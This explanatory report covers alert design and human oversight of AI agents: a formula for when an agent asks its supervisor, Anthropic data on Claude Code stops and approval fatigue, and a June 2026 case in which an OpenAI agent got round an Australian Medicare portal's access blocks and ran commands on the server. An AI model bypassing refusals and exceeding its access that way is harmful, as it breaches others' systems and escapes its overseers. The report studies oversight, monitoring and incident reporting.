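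In a randomised trial at MetroHealth (Tarabichi et al., 2022), emergency doctors and pharmacists saw sepsis alerts from Epic's original model for some patients but not for others. The patients whose alerts were visible got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. The trial had only about 600 patients in one emergency department, but it suggests that even a mediocre model can speed up treatment if its alerts reach someone who can act on them, such as the pharmacist who prepares the drug.

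A more accurate model could still achieve less if staff don't know what to do with its alerts. An air traffic controller warned of a possible collision can see both aircraft on the screen, but a nurse who learns that a patient's score has risen from 20 to 38 may not be able to tell which of dozens of measurements caused the rise. The display could list the readings that contributed most, such as a falling blood pressure, so that the nurse knows what to recheck. But these readings only explain the score, and the illness may have a different cause.

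Hospitals should measure both a model's alerts and their effects on patients. They can run a new model silently for a few months to set the alert threshold, then show its alerts for randomly chosen patients and compare treatment times, deaths and unnecessary antibiotics.

### When an AI agent should ask

An AI agent uses software tools to carry out a task, for example by editing files, running code or sending messages. At each step it can go ahead, ask its supervisor first, or go ahead and report what it did afterwards. The choice depends on the same costs as any other alert. Asking is worthwhile when

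p × r × H > C

where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, H is the harm if it is, r is the probability that asking would prevent that harm, and C is the cost of the interruption.

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's storage and is about to delete a folder that looks temporary. There is a 2 percent chance that the folder contains the only copy of something that took an employee 20 hours to make. The expected loss is 24 minutes of work (2 percent of 20 hours), and answering a question would take the employee about three minutes, so the agent should ask. If a backup could restore the folder in ten minutes, the expected loss would be only 12 seconds. In that case, the agent should delete the folder and mention the deletion in its report.

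Whether asking is worthwhile depends heavily on r. If the employee reads each question carefully, asking saves most of the 24 minutes. If she is so used to the questions that she would catch only one mistake in ten, asking saves 2.4 minutes, which is less than the interruption takes. Unnecessary questions can therefore lower r and make the necessary ones less useful.

An interruption also delays the task if the agent waits for an answer. An agent that stops to ask a question at 11 p.m. may do nothing until its supervisor wakes up. It could instead ask all the foreseeable questions before she leaves, or continue with parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If the question is whether to delete a folder, the agent could copy the folder somewhere safe before deleting it, and then it wouldn't need to ask.

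Some actions don't fit the formula because the supervisor has no right to approve them. If another organisation's server refuses an agent access, the agent's user can't authorise it to bypass the refusal. The agent should stop and report that it was refused.

### How often agents ask and people approve

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest published dataset on these interactions. It covers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and agents that customers have built on Anthropic's models. Anthropic studied its own products and used its own model, Claude, to classify the interactions, so the results need independent confirmation.

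Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This is the pattern to expect from an agent that can judge when it is likely to be wrong. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
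|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or correct it | 32% |
| To gather test results or diagnostic information | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To get passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval for an action | 11% | They had changed what they wanted | 5% |

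Only about one in nine stops was a request for approval. People most often interrupted to supply missing context, which may be more useful for a designer to know, because a person who does this is often answering a question the agent should have asked.

In these figures, requests for approval count as a reason for the agent to stop, but Claude Code also has a separate system of permission prompts, which by default ask the user to approve each command or change to a file. The cry-wolf effect occurs here too. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* acknowledges that the prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

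Users approve 93 percent of the prompts that ask them to allow a proposed action, according to Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *the human in the loop illusion*. That figure alone doesn't show that they are careless, because attentive users would also approve 93 percent if that share of the actions were fine. A company could test how carefully people read the prompts by inserting a few harmless actions that any attentive user should refuse and counting how many people approve them.

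Many users stop approving individual actions altogether. In Anthropic's data, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20 percent of the time, and by 750 sessions the figure was more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.)

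Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from checking each action beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but part of the increase may arise because a user who has turned off the prompts can refuse an action only by interrupting. People who reach 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up after ten. The number of interruptions also doesn't measure how many mistakes went unnoticed.

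Human involvement was also less common on complex tasks. Among customer-built agents, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

A designer could have an agent ask for approval only before actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimates that 0.8 percent of agents' actions are irreversible, such as emailing a customer. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day would then ask about eight of them. At five seconds per prompt, its supervisor would spend less than a minute a day on approvals, instead of 83 minutes if it asked about everything. She would have time to spend much longer on each. However, this rule would miss some serious harms, because an agent can read files it shouldn't without changing anything.

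Anthropic's auto mode uses software to decide whether an action can go ahead without the user's approval. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thinks this is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps. But in a comparison he discusses, auto mode would still have failed to prevent the action in 11 percent of cases. Users who rely on auto mode need to know this figure because they no longer check each action themselves.

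### The Medicare portal intrusion

In June 2026, an AI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public Australian government website for figures on health spending, and the government didn't learn of it for almost 12 weeks. The agent was an experimental model that OpenAI was using internally, without the full safeguards of its public products.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The portal blocked some of its requests. The agent "found a way around those blocks", according to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence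 that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records.

Most of the dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the intrusion | 54 |
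| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports Albanese's statement that 84 days passed before the email. That period is measured from 18 June, the date in the United States.

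The longest delay came before anyone at OpenAI is known to have noticed the intrusion. The company found it when reviewing earlier runs after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, so it must have kept some record of the agent's activity. The public accounts do not show what that record contained, whether any automatic monitor flagged the activity in June, or who received any such alert. They also do not show whether the portal's refusals alerted anyone at Services Australia.

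OpenAI probably had no effective alarm for this at the time. At a parliamentary hearing in October, its executives said it had added live monitoring of models during tests and alarms for unexpected internet use, among other precautions (Ubirata Online's *OpenAI admite que resposta a invasão de sites do governo Australian*). They said the new system had let OpenAI warn the government of New South Wales about a later intrusion within 48 hours. That would be a large improvement, though it is the company's own account of a single case.

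Such an alarm has to be very selective. OpenAI's review covered billions of training and evaluation runs. If a monitor wrongly flagged one run in 10,000, a billion runs would produce 100,000 false alarms. Checking them at ten minutes each would take eight people a year. If the monitor wrongly flagged only one run in a million, one person could check the false alarms in about a month. An alarm for an agent that gets into a server after being denied access might be rare enough to be practical.

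### Twenty-nine days of checking

OpenAI then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. During that time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in person, and the subject did not come up (Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying Guardian Australia).

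A company that reviews billions of runs can reasonably argue for checking suspicious ones before reporting them. It will find many, and if it reported them all, government agencies would soon stop reading its emails. Uber gave a similar reason for withholding its car's braking while the software checked a hazard, but in both cases the check took time that somebody else needed.

The agent had found a flaw in the portal's public interface that anyone who discovered it could use without an account or password, and the flaw stayed open while OpenAI investigated. A short warning in August that a model might have got into the server would have let Services Australia start its own checks four weeks earlier. If the warning had been wrong, the agency's security staff would have lost perhaps a few days.

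The extra time didn't produce an accurate report either. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. It later said that the model had retrieved credentials. Since a first report may be wrong even after weeks of checking, it makes more sense to send one early, mark it as provisional and correct it later.

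OpenAI also chose a poor way to deliver the message. It emailed an address for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day and which, according to the minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, tended to receive hoaxes. Nobody noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Staff then took four days to confirm the flaw, partly because of a weekend. A phone call to a named person could have avoided most of the first delay and perhaps some of the second, since the caller could have answered questions.

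The further delay in telling the prime minister's office probably did less harm, because the portal was offline by then. But the AI Safety Institute could have helped earlier, for example by asking OpenAI whether its models had visited other government sites. They had visited three. When an adviser asked whether anyone had told the institute, Services Australia's head of information security replied that no one had, because his team had concentrated on verifying and fixing the problem.

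OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and said it should have handled its response better. A government review later made 18 recommendations, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026)). The government accepted them all but did not publish the review's findings. As of 10 November, there was no reporting duty or start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

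Any such rule will have to specify when the notification period starts. If it starts when a company confirms an incident, the company can extend the deadline by investigating for longer. If it starts at the first credible evidence, a 72-hour limit would have required OpenAI to notify Services Australia by about 15 August. Neither version would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the intrusion, because a rule would also have to require monitoring to do that.

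### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act has a rule on human oversight, Article 14, which applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as some of those used in hiring, education and policing. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
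- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Providers were due to comply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that already need EU safety approval. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these deadlines to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in those products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

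Article 14 covers much of what a supervisor needs, but it sets no limit on false alarms and no minimum warning time. A provider could also easily satisfy the requirement about automation bias by adding a paragraph to the manual, even though Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent the bias. It would be better to test whether users notice when the system is wrong. Most coding assistants are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 will probably not apply to their permission prompts.
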